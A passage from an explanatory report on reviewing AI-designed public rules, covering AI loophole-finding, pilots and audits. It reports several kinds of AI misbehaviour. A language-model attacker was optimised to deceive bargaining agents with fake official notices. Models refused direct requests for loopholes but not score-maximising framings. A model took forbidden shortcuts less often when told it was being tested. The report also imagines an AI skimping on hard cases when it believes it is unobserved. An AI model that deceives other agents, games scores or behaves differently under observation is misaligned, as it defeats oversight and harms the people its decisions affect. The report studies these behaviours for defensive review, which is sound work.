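3. A second model acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list.
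4. Plans that violate an earlier patch earn nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank in the group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like the successful ones.
5. The system turns each successful exploit into a patch, adds it to the rules and starts the next round.

On the 32 real rule sets, the trained model found 61.25 percent of the loopholes that the authorities later closed, and 90.85 percent of the strategies it produced matched one of those loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that left the model's weights unchanged and produced the same number of plans.

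| Method | Known loopholes found, real rules | Strategies that matched one, real rules | Found, invented rules | Found, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| One large batch of plans | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |

Training had a clear advantage only on the real rules. The untrained model already found more than half of those loopholes in one batch, perhaps because it had read about them, as all of them are publicly documented. The fictional worlds are a better test of whether a model can find a loophole it hasn't read about, and a single large batch did best on them. A model trained on the real rules also improved on the other two sets. Its best saved version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both, although choosing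 the best version after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement.

The 90.85 percent figure counts a new loophole as a miss, and a match doesn't show that a plan would work in practice. A language model decided what counted as a match. Its judgments were the same as those of people on 93 of the 100 pairs that people checked, but it was sometimes too lenient. Broad plans can match many loopholes at once, and one airline plan matched nine out of ten.

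About 13 percent of the distinct strategies on the real rules matched no known loophole. Some of these may be real discoveries. In the drug patent rules, the model's early finds corresponded first to a 2003 law and then to a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and its later ones to bills that Congress hasn't passed. But the model's training data could also have covered those bills. Liu and colleagues say that a human expert should verify any loophole before anyone acts on it.

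The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to maximize a score. When the trained model reviewed its own exploits, it flagged only 37 percent of them on average, so a board shouldn't rely on a vendor's designer to report the weaknesses in its own rules. Making penalties 20 times as large delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found.

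Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of real damage. Their simulator simplifies how institutions work, and the list of known loopholes is incomplete. They replicated the main result with four other open models, which found 46 to 52 percent of the known loopholes. They didn't test the strongest commercial models, and they didn't test human red teams or monitoring after adoption as defenses.

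### Searching tax law

An AI system can produce a plausible exploit in seconds, but confirming that it works may take an expert days. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, mostly from a public Internal Revenue Service list. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour.

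The researchers gave o1-preview and Claude 3.5 the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers and 7 of Claude 3.5's. One of o1-preview's answers seems to be a new scheme that would give a taxpayer most of a loss but little of the matching gain. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier mention of it.

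Other models were poor at rejecting strategies that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it definitely wouldn't work, then asked models whether it was at least legally viable. Three reasoning models rated 12, 14 and 20 of the 36 broken strategies as at least viable. None rated a broken strategy as correct, but the researchers had revised the broken steps until none did. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better on both tasks. A reviewer can still use the same test by mixing deliberately broken exploits into the findings and seeing whether the checker rejects them.

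Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, avoided some of this uncertainty by writing selected laws as code. Their program starts with an American company that owns a technology patent. It tries many ways of setting up subsidiaries abroad and licensing the patent between them, and calculates the tax on each. It then compares arrangements that earn revenue in the same four countries. Profit after tax should be nearly the same across these arrangements because the underlying business is the same, but the profits fell into distinct groups. The most profitable group relied unusually often on particular Dutch tax provisions. The program had rediscovered the main features of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies had used to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

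This was an easier search than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen which laws to encode and knew which scheme they hoped to find. The program can't find a loophole that depends on a law nobody has encoded. Fratrič and colleagues say translating law into code is their main bottleneck.

A reviewer can look for loopholes without code by describing the same activity in two ways and checking whether the rule treats them differently. For example, a house may escape a water surcharge by splitting the same water use between two meters. A farm that bids under two names gets two rebates, even though it needs only one permit.

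### Attacking the people who use the rules

An attacker may mislead the other participants instead of exploiting the rules. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that bargain, trade and bid for their users. The attacker was also a language model. The researchers generated variations of its instructions, kept those that earned the most money and repeated the process. They gave the attacker no list of attack types and used no judge to decide whether its behavior was malicious.

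In one game, two agents divide 100 points, and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points of profit to share. Either agent can refuse and make zero profit. Before the search, the attacker made an average profit of 20 to 22. Afterward it made 39 to 65, depending on which of six models it faced. Any profit above 40 means the other agent accepted a loss when it could have refused.

The successful messages often looked like ordinary negotiation or notices from the organizers, and some misstated how the game calculated profits. In the permit auction, a farm could send its rivals' bidding software a fake notice that the authority will reject bids above 5. The board can reduce this risk by publishing all official announcements in one place and having bidders ignore any that appear elsewhere.

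Wang and colleagues also had each target model summarize its worst losses as a short list of warnings, which they added to its instructions. Against the same attacker, the targets' average results in this game went from losses to profits of between 1.55 and 9.30, still less than half of the 20 they would get from an even split. Early tests against newly optimized attackers mostly went well, but some targets needed more rounds.

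### Patching the cause

Suppose the board learns of the deal between Farms B and C and adds the sentence "No farm may pay another to change its bid." Farm B can lend Farm C a tractor instead. The two farms can also each bid just under 10, which requires no payment.

This happens because Farm C's bid determines Farm B's rebate. If the board drops the rebates and spends all the money on the town, Farm C can no longer help Farm B by bidding high, but Farm B can still help Farm A by bidding low. A minimum price of 6 would reduce their gain from that deal from 3 to 2, but the permit would go unsold in any year when no farm valued it at 6 or more.

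A patch can make an exploit more profitable, as happened in California's electricity market. In the summer of 2000, the grid operator lowered its price cap from $750 to $500 and then to $250. This widened the gap between prices inside and outside the state, which increased the profit from exporting California's power and selling it back as an import. In June 2001, federal regulators limited prices across the western states, which removed much of that gap. Prices fell that summer, although energy conservation, long-term contracts and cheaper natural gas also helped.

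To study the effects of prolonged patching, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real rule sets. They found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, with new ones appearing throughout. Many patches restricted whatever the scoring system measured but did not block the method itself, so later plans often used the same method in language that sounded more compliant.

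Patching still helped. The most profitable exploits appeared in the first half of training, and in four of the five rule sets, no plan in the final round satisfied all the patches. A board that waits for a round with no new exploits may wait forever, so it would do better to stop when the harm from the remaining exploits falls below a limit it set beforehand.

The board can test a patch by asking new attackers to make the same profit by any route. If they succeed, the patch has probably changed only the wording. Someone also has to repeat the earlier checks, because a patch can invalidate a proof or introduce another loophole.

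### How many flaws did the attackers miss?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted this method, known as capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The estimate helps them decide whether to inspect again.

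Suppose two independent teams attack the permit rules. Team 1 finds 12 flaws and Team 2 finds 10, including 6 that Team 1 also found. Team 2 found half of Team 1's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Since it found 10, there are probably about 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws that each team found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives a total of 19.4 with a standard error of about 3, so anywhere from 0 to 9 flaws could easily remain unfound.

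False findings raise the estimate, because two teams rarely make the same mistake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to wildlife surveys in which errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If 2 of Team 2's 10 flaws aren't real, the estimated total falls to 12 × 8 / 6 = 16, with only 2 still unfound. The estimate is also too high if nobody notices that the teams have described the same flaw differently. The board should therefore confirm every finding and group the findings by cause before it counts them.

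Shared blind spots are more dangerous, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the rules contain 30 flaws, but 10 involve river gauges, which neither team understands. Each team finds about half of the other 20, and together they find 16. The formula still gives a total of 20, so the board expects 4 unfound flaws when there are 14. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends versions that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others.

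Two AI red teams may share many blind spots even if they use models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. Combining people and AI may help. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors found 57 percent of the known usability problems in a piece of software, and adding Google's Gemini raised the share to 84 percent.

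When the method's assumptions fail, the estimate doesn't show it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from several incomplete logs. When the logs lost records independently, the 95 percent intervals contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. Theodoro then raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could never record. The intervals hardly widened, but they contained the true number only 19 percent of the time.

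An approval-seeking designer can cause the same failure. Suppose the vendor ran its own AI red team on 1,000 drafts and submitted the one with the fewest findings. The flaws that remain are mostly ones that such teams miss. If the board's two AI teams then each find the same 2 flaws, the formula gives an estimated total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which implies that none are left to find. The board would get the same estimate for an almost perfect rule, so it couldn't tell the two apart. Its tests should include attackers whose methods the vendor couldn't have practiced against, such as a retired water manager or a lawyer who represents farms.

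The board can also plant flaws and see how many the team finds. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, had lawyers plant flaws in existing laws. The lawyers chose clauses that much of a law depended on and made small, plausible changes that stopped the law from working. Each flaw took 3 to 10 hours to write. The best AI model in mid-2025 found only 10 percent of them, though newer models may find more.

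If a team finds 6 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the real total is about 20, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find. Real flaws that survived the vendor's selection are probably harder to find. The board should also spread the planted flaws over several copies of the rules. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found that language models overlooked more security flaws in software when one file contained many.

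Some flaws go unnoticed for a long time. Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but Sadler and Sherburn describe how Australians discovered only in 2017 that several sitting members might be ineligible. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was at risk, and the crisis took about 18 months to resolve.

### Should anyone publish the exploits?

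Publishing a flaw in a proposal is usually safe, because nobody can exploit a rule that isn't in force. Publishing is riskier if another district already uses a similar rule, or if the flaw is in current law. Sadler and Sherburn point out that software companies can fix a flaw quickly, while a legislature may take much longer. Anyone can use an exploit that becomes public before the law is fixed.

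Researchers have therefore held some findings back. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 strategies, gave all of them to IRS researchers, and offered the rest to researchers who agree to conditions on their use. They did publish the apparently new scheme. Liu and colleagues described types of loopholes but withheld detailed plans for exploiting current rules.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. The farms can't judge whether the board has fixed a flaw if they don't know what it was, and an official who knows about it could tip off a friend. Other people may also use the same AI tools to find the flaw. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that an AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally" might find exploits too complicated for people ever to notice.

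A reasonable compromise is for the water authority to announce immediately which part of the rules has a problem and who could lose money, but to publish the steps of the exploit only after a patch takes effect. Until then, it should keep a list of everyone who knows the steps and bar those people from bidding or advising a farm.

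## Running a pilot and widening it in stages

A red team can show that a trick is possible, but not how many people will use it or what else they will do once the rule is in force. To find that out, the reviewer can run a pilot, which is a limited real-world trial before general adoption. Suppose a state is considering the $20 monthly drought surcharge on heavy water users for 1,000 towns. The state could proceed like this:

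1. Choose the towns by lottery from the full list of 1,000. Towns that volunteer probably care more about saving water than the rest do.
2. Randomize at the level where effects spread. Neighbors compare bills and copy each other, so the state should assign whole towns to the surcharge instead of individual households. If several towns share an aquifer, it should assign them together.
3. Publish the outcomes, the date of the analysis and the stopping rules before the pilot starts. One rule might be to stop if more than 2 percent of households fall behind on their bills.
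4. Measure harms outside the group that pays, such as in neighboring towns and on farms that use the same river.
5. Widen only after a set delay, for example to 120 towns after two years and 400 after four. Draw the order by lottery, so that the towns still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

The analysis date matters because each extra check for a benefit raises the chance of finding one that isn't real. If officials test for an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level and stop as soon as they find one, a surcharge that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 14 percent of the time with five checks and 19 percent with ten. They can still check for harm as often as they like, because stopping a harmless surcharge by mistake does less damage than continuing a harmful one.

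### How many towns are enough?

Suppose 20 towns introduce the surcharge, 20 others don't, and each town has 500 households. The state then has readings from 20,000 meters, but households in the same town share the same weather, soil and local news, so each extra household adds less information than the one before. The within-town correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation between households that comes from differences between towns. Readings from $k$ towns with $m$ households each carry about as much information as

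$$n = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent households. With a correlation of 0.05, the 20,000 households are worth only 20,000 / 25.95, or about 770.

| Towns | Households per town | Meters | Equivalent independent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 770 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 797 |
| 80 | 250 | 20,000 | 1,487 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 5,797 |

Reading ten times as many meters in the same 40 towns adds almost no evidence, while spreading the same number of meters over more towns adds a great deal. A vendor who advertises a pilot with 200,000 households may therefore have less evidence than one whose 20,000 households are spread over more towns.

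Even 40 towns may be too few. Suppose, as in the earlier example town, that half the households use 6,000 gallons a month and half use 14,000. The standard deviation is then 4,000 gallons, and the difference between the two groups of towns has a standard error of about 290 gallons. A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 800 gallons here. In the example, the surcharge saved 200 gallons per household, while one flawed simulation predicted 1,000. The pilot could probably show that the simulation was wrong, but it would usually fail to detect the real saving.

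Detecting a saving of 200 gallons would take about 650 towns. The state can reduce this to about 125 by adjusting for each town's readings from the year before, if towns' averages have a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next.

Rare harms need a separate calculation. Suppose 60 towns use the surcharge for a year and none has a serious failure, such as a billing error that leads the utility to cut off people who have paid. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 60 towns is $(1-p)^{60}$, which is still 5 percent when $p$ is 4.9 percent. So the state can't rule out a failure rate of about 5 percent, which would mean about 50 failures across all 1,000 towns. For any trial without failures, the highest rate the state can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of towns. Ruling out a rate above half a percent would therefore take about 600 towns without a failure.

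The calculation also assumes that the towns fail independently. If the surcharge causes trouble only in a severe drought, a pilot in 60 towns during a rainy year won't detect the trouble.

### Early sites are rarely typical

A large, randomized pilot can still mislead if its sites differ from those that come later. The best evidence comes from a program similar to the surcharge, in which the US company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbors' and gave tips for reducing it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyzed 111 randomized trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

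The first ten trials included 508,000 households spread around the country. Allcott used their results to predict the savings at the other 101 sites, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error given that the press had reported savings of about 2 percent from the early sites. Across a national program, the error would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

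Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the program sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. These choices were sensible and involved no cheating, but they meant that the early results predicted the later ones poorly. Allcott concludes that even 111 trials might not allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country, although trials at other sites still predicted a site's results better than a non-randomized study at the site itself.

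Medicine has had the same problem. Two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott cites research showing that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials, and some of those patients might have done better with drugs.

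The selection of trials that reviewers hear about can also mislead them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomized trials of "nudges", such as reminders and simpler letters, that two US government units had run on 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, which are more likely to find large effects by luck.

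A vendor has the same opportunity. If it runs 50 small pilots and shows the state the best three, the results will look good even if the rule does nothing. The state should ask for a public register that lists each pilot before it begins, and should treat results from any unregistered pilot as advertising.

### Who runs the pilot

In 2009, Kenya's government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on short-term contracts. Earlier trials in several countries had found that contract teachers improved learning at low cost. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this would hold if the government ran the program.

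Researchers randomly assigned 192 public primary schools to three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teacher. In the second, the charity World Vision Kenya managed the hiring of one contract teacher per school. In the third, the Ministry of Education managed the hiring under the same contract terms. After 17 months, the program had raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations in World Vision's schools, but its effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

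The ministry had filled the jobs about as well as World Vision, with a contract teacher in 88 percent of its schools at some point during the pilot, compared with 86 percent of World Vision's. But its schools received fewer monitoring visits, and its teachers waited longer for their pay. Politics probably mattered too. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union fought the plan and demanded permanent jobs at union wages. Surveys suggest that teachers in the ministry's schools then stopped believing that their jobs depended on how well they taught.

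Bold and colleagues call their evidence about these causes tentative. The estimate for the ministry's schools also depends on how the analysis handles their higher starting scores. But the study compares the two organizations directly, which is unusual because most pilots test only one.

The pilot also tested several versions of the contract. The best results, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, came from schools that paid the higher salary and trained parents' committees to oversee the teacher, although few schools tried this combination. The government didn't use the most successful versions in its national program. It hired the 18,000 teachers a year before the pilot ended, without waiting for the results.

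For the surcharge, the towns' own billing clerks should run the pilot, with the budget they would have after it ends. If the vendor sends engineers to fix every wrong bill in the 20 pilot towns, the results won't show whether the clerks can manage without them. The state also needs a legal or contractual barrier to widening the pilot early, because pressure to do so may come from outside the agency in charge of it.

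### Gains that come from someone else

Suppose a town has 10 vacancies and 20 people looking for work, and a program coaches 10 of them. If 7 of the coached people find jobs and only 3 of the others do, coaching seems to raise a person's chance of finding a job by 40 percentage points. But 10 people would have found jobs without the program, so it only changed who got them.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment in France that could detect this. They first assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of its young, educated job-seekers to help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). They then drew lots to choose who would get job placement assistance. They could then compare unassisted job-seekers in markets where many others got help with job-seekers in markets where nobody did.

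Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, job-seekers assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of job-seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The overall net benefit was very small. An ordinary trial that compared people within each city would have counted the losses of those who got no help as part of the program's success.

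The surcharge could similarly shift water use from one town to another. If households fill their pools from tanker trucks, their metered use falls, but the water comes from another town's wells. To detect this, the state could vary the share of towns with the surcharge from one river basin to the next and monitor wells in every town. This requires more towns because the state has to estimate the effect on outsiders as well as on those who pay.

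### Participants who are still learning

The vendor's original permit auction, in which a losing farm can raise its own rebate by overbidding, would look good in a short pilot. Suppose Farm B discovers this slowly. It starts with an honest bid of 8 and raises it by 0.5 each year when it sees it has earned more. Farms A and C keep bidding 10 and 5.

| Year | Farm B's bid | Farm A's net gain | Farm B's net gain |
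|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4.33 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 3.67 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 9.99 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

A one-year pilot would match the vendor's table exactly. If the board ran a longer pilot and recorded the bids as well as the winner, it would notice by the third year that Farm B was still changing its behavior. It should wait until the bids settle before widening the pilot, even if the planned delay is over.

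People also have less reason to learn how to exploit a rule that may soon end. Farm B can gain at most about $667 a year by overbidding. If it had to pay a consultant $1,500 to work out how to do this, it wouldn't recover the cost during a two-year pilot. Under a permanent rule, it could make a profit by the end of the third year, and the consultant could sell the same advice to farms in other districts. A pilot that everyone knows will end in two years may therefore show honest bidding, however carefully the board measures it.

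The board could reduce this problem by promising the pilot farms that their rules will stay in place for ten years, even if no other district adopts them. But if the auction proves harmful, the board would have to break its promise or compensate the farms. It could also pay a consultant to advise the farms from the start, which would speed up their learning at little cost. The pilot would then show what skilled bidders eventually do, but not how soon ordinary bidders would do it.

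### Legal permission to experiment

Charging a household $20 because its town lost a lottery may be illegal unless a law allows the experiment. Governments use several legal tools to allow such experiments, and Balkinization (2015), a law blog, recommends three that set when a rule applies. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, a sunrise clause delays a rule until a later date or event, and an experimental regulation applies for a limited time, usually to a limited group.

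A regulatory sandbox usually tests a product instead of a rule. Lawfare's *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* explains that a policy experiment applies new rules to existing products, while a sandbox relaxes existing rules so companies can try new products. It also proposes short government trials that test new rules and new products together. Such trials would suit a rule that an AI system operates.

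Germany makes heavy use of experimental clauses, which loosen parts of a law, often for a fixed period. Mathews (2026), in *Turbulent Times Call For Experimental Law*, describes Munich officials discussing the city's autonomous bus trial and asking what it means "when the law is an experiment too". Mathews argues that legislatures can no longer keep up with events by observing a problem, debating it and passing a rule meant to last for decades. One German clause lets transport authorities waive licensing rules for up to five years to test a new kind of service. Ride-pooling companies operated under this clause, and in 2021 parliament created permanent license categories for services like theirs.

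Stockholm tested a congestion charge on drivers entering its center from January to July 2006. Traffic across the center's boundary fell by about a fifth and rose again when the trial ended. The trial was set to end automatically, so residents could compare life with and without the charge before they voted on it. A narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, which returned in 2007.

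Sandboxes have produced less evidence of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The European Commission began consulting on common rules for them in December 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Spain started early and admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and the main public result has been guidance on complying with the law. Companies in Britain's financial sandbox, which opened in 2016, raised about 15 percent more capital after they entered, but a reviewer would want to know whether their customers were better off.

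Utah created an AI sandbox in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* argues that experimenting this way is often easier than waiting for legislators to change many separate laws. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew some prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the system then handles that class without them. This widens the pilot in stages, but even if the doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 percent.

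Most sandboxes also choose from companies that apply, so their results have the same weakness as those from Opower's early sites. It is unclear how far organizations other than companies can use sandboxes. Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) presents a study that compares 16 sandboxes to answer this question. Ranchordás's *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) recommends borrowing methods from social science field experiments to make both sandboxes and experimental regulations more objective.

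Definitions need attention before any of these trials. If one town counts households by meter and another by family, the state is testing two different surcharges. Legal Theory Blog's *Novelli et al. on Conceptual Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proposal for experimental lawmaking that addresses this problem. The proposal assumes that when many groups draft a law together, they often unintentionally leave its key concepts vague.

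Critics of experimental law raise two opposite concerns. Lawfare has argued that many policy "experiments" lack a testable hypothesis or a plan to analyze the results, and that laws without an expiration date tend to stay on the books. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that treating the AI Act as a permanent experiment makes the rules less stable. A household deciding whether to replace its lawn would want to know if the surcharge will still exist in five years. Publishing the pilot's end date and the conditions for renewal partly addresses both concerns.

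### How a fixed rule can pass a pilot and fail later

The text of a fixed rule can contain dates, size thresholds or delayed costs that make it work differently after a trial ends, even though the rule has no way of detecting the trial. Suppose the state pilots the surcharge for two years in 20 towns, and the vendor's text includes these clauses.

| Clause | During the pilot | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
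| From the fourth year, the monthly charge is $60 | Households pay $20 | Households pay $60 |
| If more than 50 towns take part, a contractor hears appeals for a $100 fee | Town staff hear appeals for free | Appealing a $20 charge costs $100 |
| A household that stays within the limit all year earns a $200 credit, payable after five years | The surcharge brings in money | The credits cost more than the surcharge brings in |

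The last clause describes what is hardest to notice in the pilot's accounts. In the earlier example of a town with 100 households, 40 keep paying the surcharge, which brings in $9,600 a year. The other 60 stay within the limit and earn credits worth $12,000 a year. The town therefore loses $2,400 a year, but its bank balance grows throughout the pilot.

An approval-seeking designer could produce such clauses without intending to deceive. If training rewards it for results measured at two years, it has a reason to move benefits into those two years and costs out of them. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts by their simulated two-year results would have a similar effect.

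Human drafters have done this deliberately. In 2001 the US Congress passed a large tax cut that would expire at the end of 2010. It included the expiry date mainly because Senate rules made it much harder to pass a bill that increased deficits beyond the budget window. Congress later made most of the cuts permanent.

The state can find many of these clauses by having someone list every date, threshold and delegated power in the text and ask the vendor to justify each one. It can also simulate the rules with the date set ten years ahead and all 1,000 towns included. An accountant should record each promised credit as a cost in the year a household earns it. Finally, the state should require the adopted text to match the piloted text, so that nobody can add a clause after the pilot.

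These precautions have drawbacks. Banning all dates and thresholds would make the rule worse, because some are useful, such as a grace period for fixing leaks. Accountants may disagree about how many households will claim a credit in five years. A longer pilot would reveal more problems that take time to appear, but it would postpone the benefits. If the surcharge saves 200 gallons per household per month, each year of delay in the other 980 towns wastes about 1.2 billion gallons.

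### When the system can recognize a test

An AI system that operates a rule can behave differently because it is being tested. Suppose the state uses one to decide which households are too poor to pay the surcharge. The system might assess each case carefully during the pilot, when officials review every decision, but reject difficult applications to save effort once it concludes that nobody is reviewing its work.

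Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. From the 2009 to the 2015 model years, the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers at a standard pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software detected these conditions from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained software of this kind.

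Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models.

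Volkswagen's employees had to write the detection software, but an AI system may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a model it had tested before release usually considered that it might be in an evaluation. Recognizing a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, so evidence about whether its behavior changes is more important.

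A small experiment suggests that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

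Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal signals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model) and 36 percent of those for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reviewer therefore can't correct the audit's results for it.

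The state could run a version of the benchmark experiment on its own system by submitting the same hardship applications twice, once with a note that the decisions are part of a test and once without, and comparing the results. This takes little effort, but only a difference is informative. If the decisions match, the system may be consistent, or it may have treated both batches as a test. Matching decisions can also be equally bad. Fable 5.1, for example, took shortcuts at a high rate in both conditions.

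A better safeguard is to continue the audits after adoption, so that the pilot and ordinary operation are hard to tell apart. Officials would draw applications at random and decide them again by hand. They should draw them only after the system's decisions are final, so that it can't identify the audited cases in advance. If the system wrongly decides 1 percent of cases, 300 audits have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision. At two hours each, they would take 600 hours of staff time.

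Secrecy is harder to maintain during the pilot. Households have a right to know that they are part of a trial, and some will mention it in their applications. The vendor's engineers will also know if they run the system. The state could run the software on its own computers and remove references to the pilot from the applications, but this takes money and technical staff that a small agency may not have.

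The auditors should also collect their own evidence. If the state judges the system by its written explanations, it relies on evidence the system controls, much as regulators relied on laboratory tests that Volkswagen's software could recognize. Phone calls to a random sample of rejected households would show whether they could afford the charge. These calls cost more than reading explanations and intrude on people's privacy, so the state should keep the sample small and let people refuse.

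An update can make the pilot's results out of date, so the state should approve a specific version of the software and repeat at least part of the pilot after any major change. This will delay improvements, and the state will need an exception for urgent security fixes. It could then audit decisions made just before and after each fix to see whether the fix had changed anything else.

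## Reviewing the proposal with human judges and AI assistants

Proofs, simulations, attacks and pilots all produce results that somebody has to read before a vote. In Kingsland that reading seems to have taken minutes. A water board that wants its review to find errors could handle the permit auction like this:

1. Before any proposal arrives, each member writes down alone what the problem is and what would make them vote no.
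2. The clerk hands out at least two rival proposals and the existing rule, in random order and without the vendors' names.
3. The board sets a voting date that gives the slowest reader enough time.
4. Each member traces one case by hand, choosing a case that the vendor didn't supply.
5. Each member records a vote with reasons, for a yes as well as a no, before the board discusses anything.

Tracing a case could have exposed the flaw in the vendor's original auction within minutes. A member who changed Farm B's bid from 8 to 9 would see the farm's gain rise from 2.67 to 3.

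Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Otherwise nobody rechecks the cases where a reviewer agreed too easily.

### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

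| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
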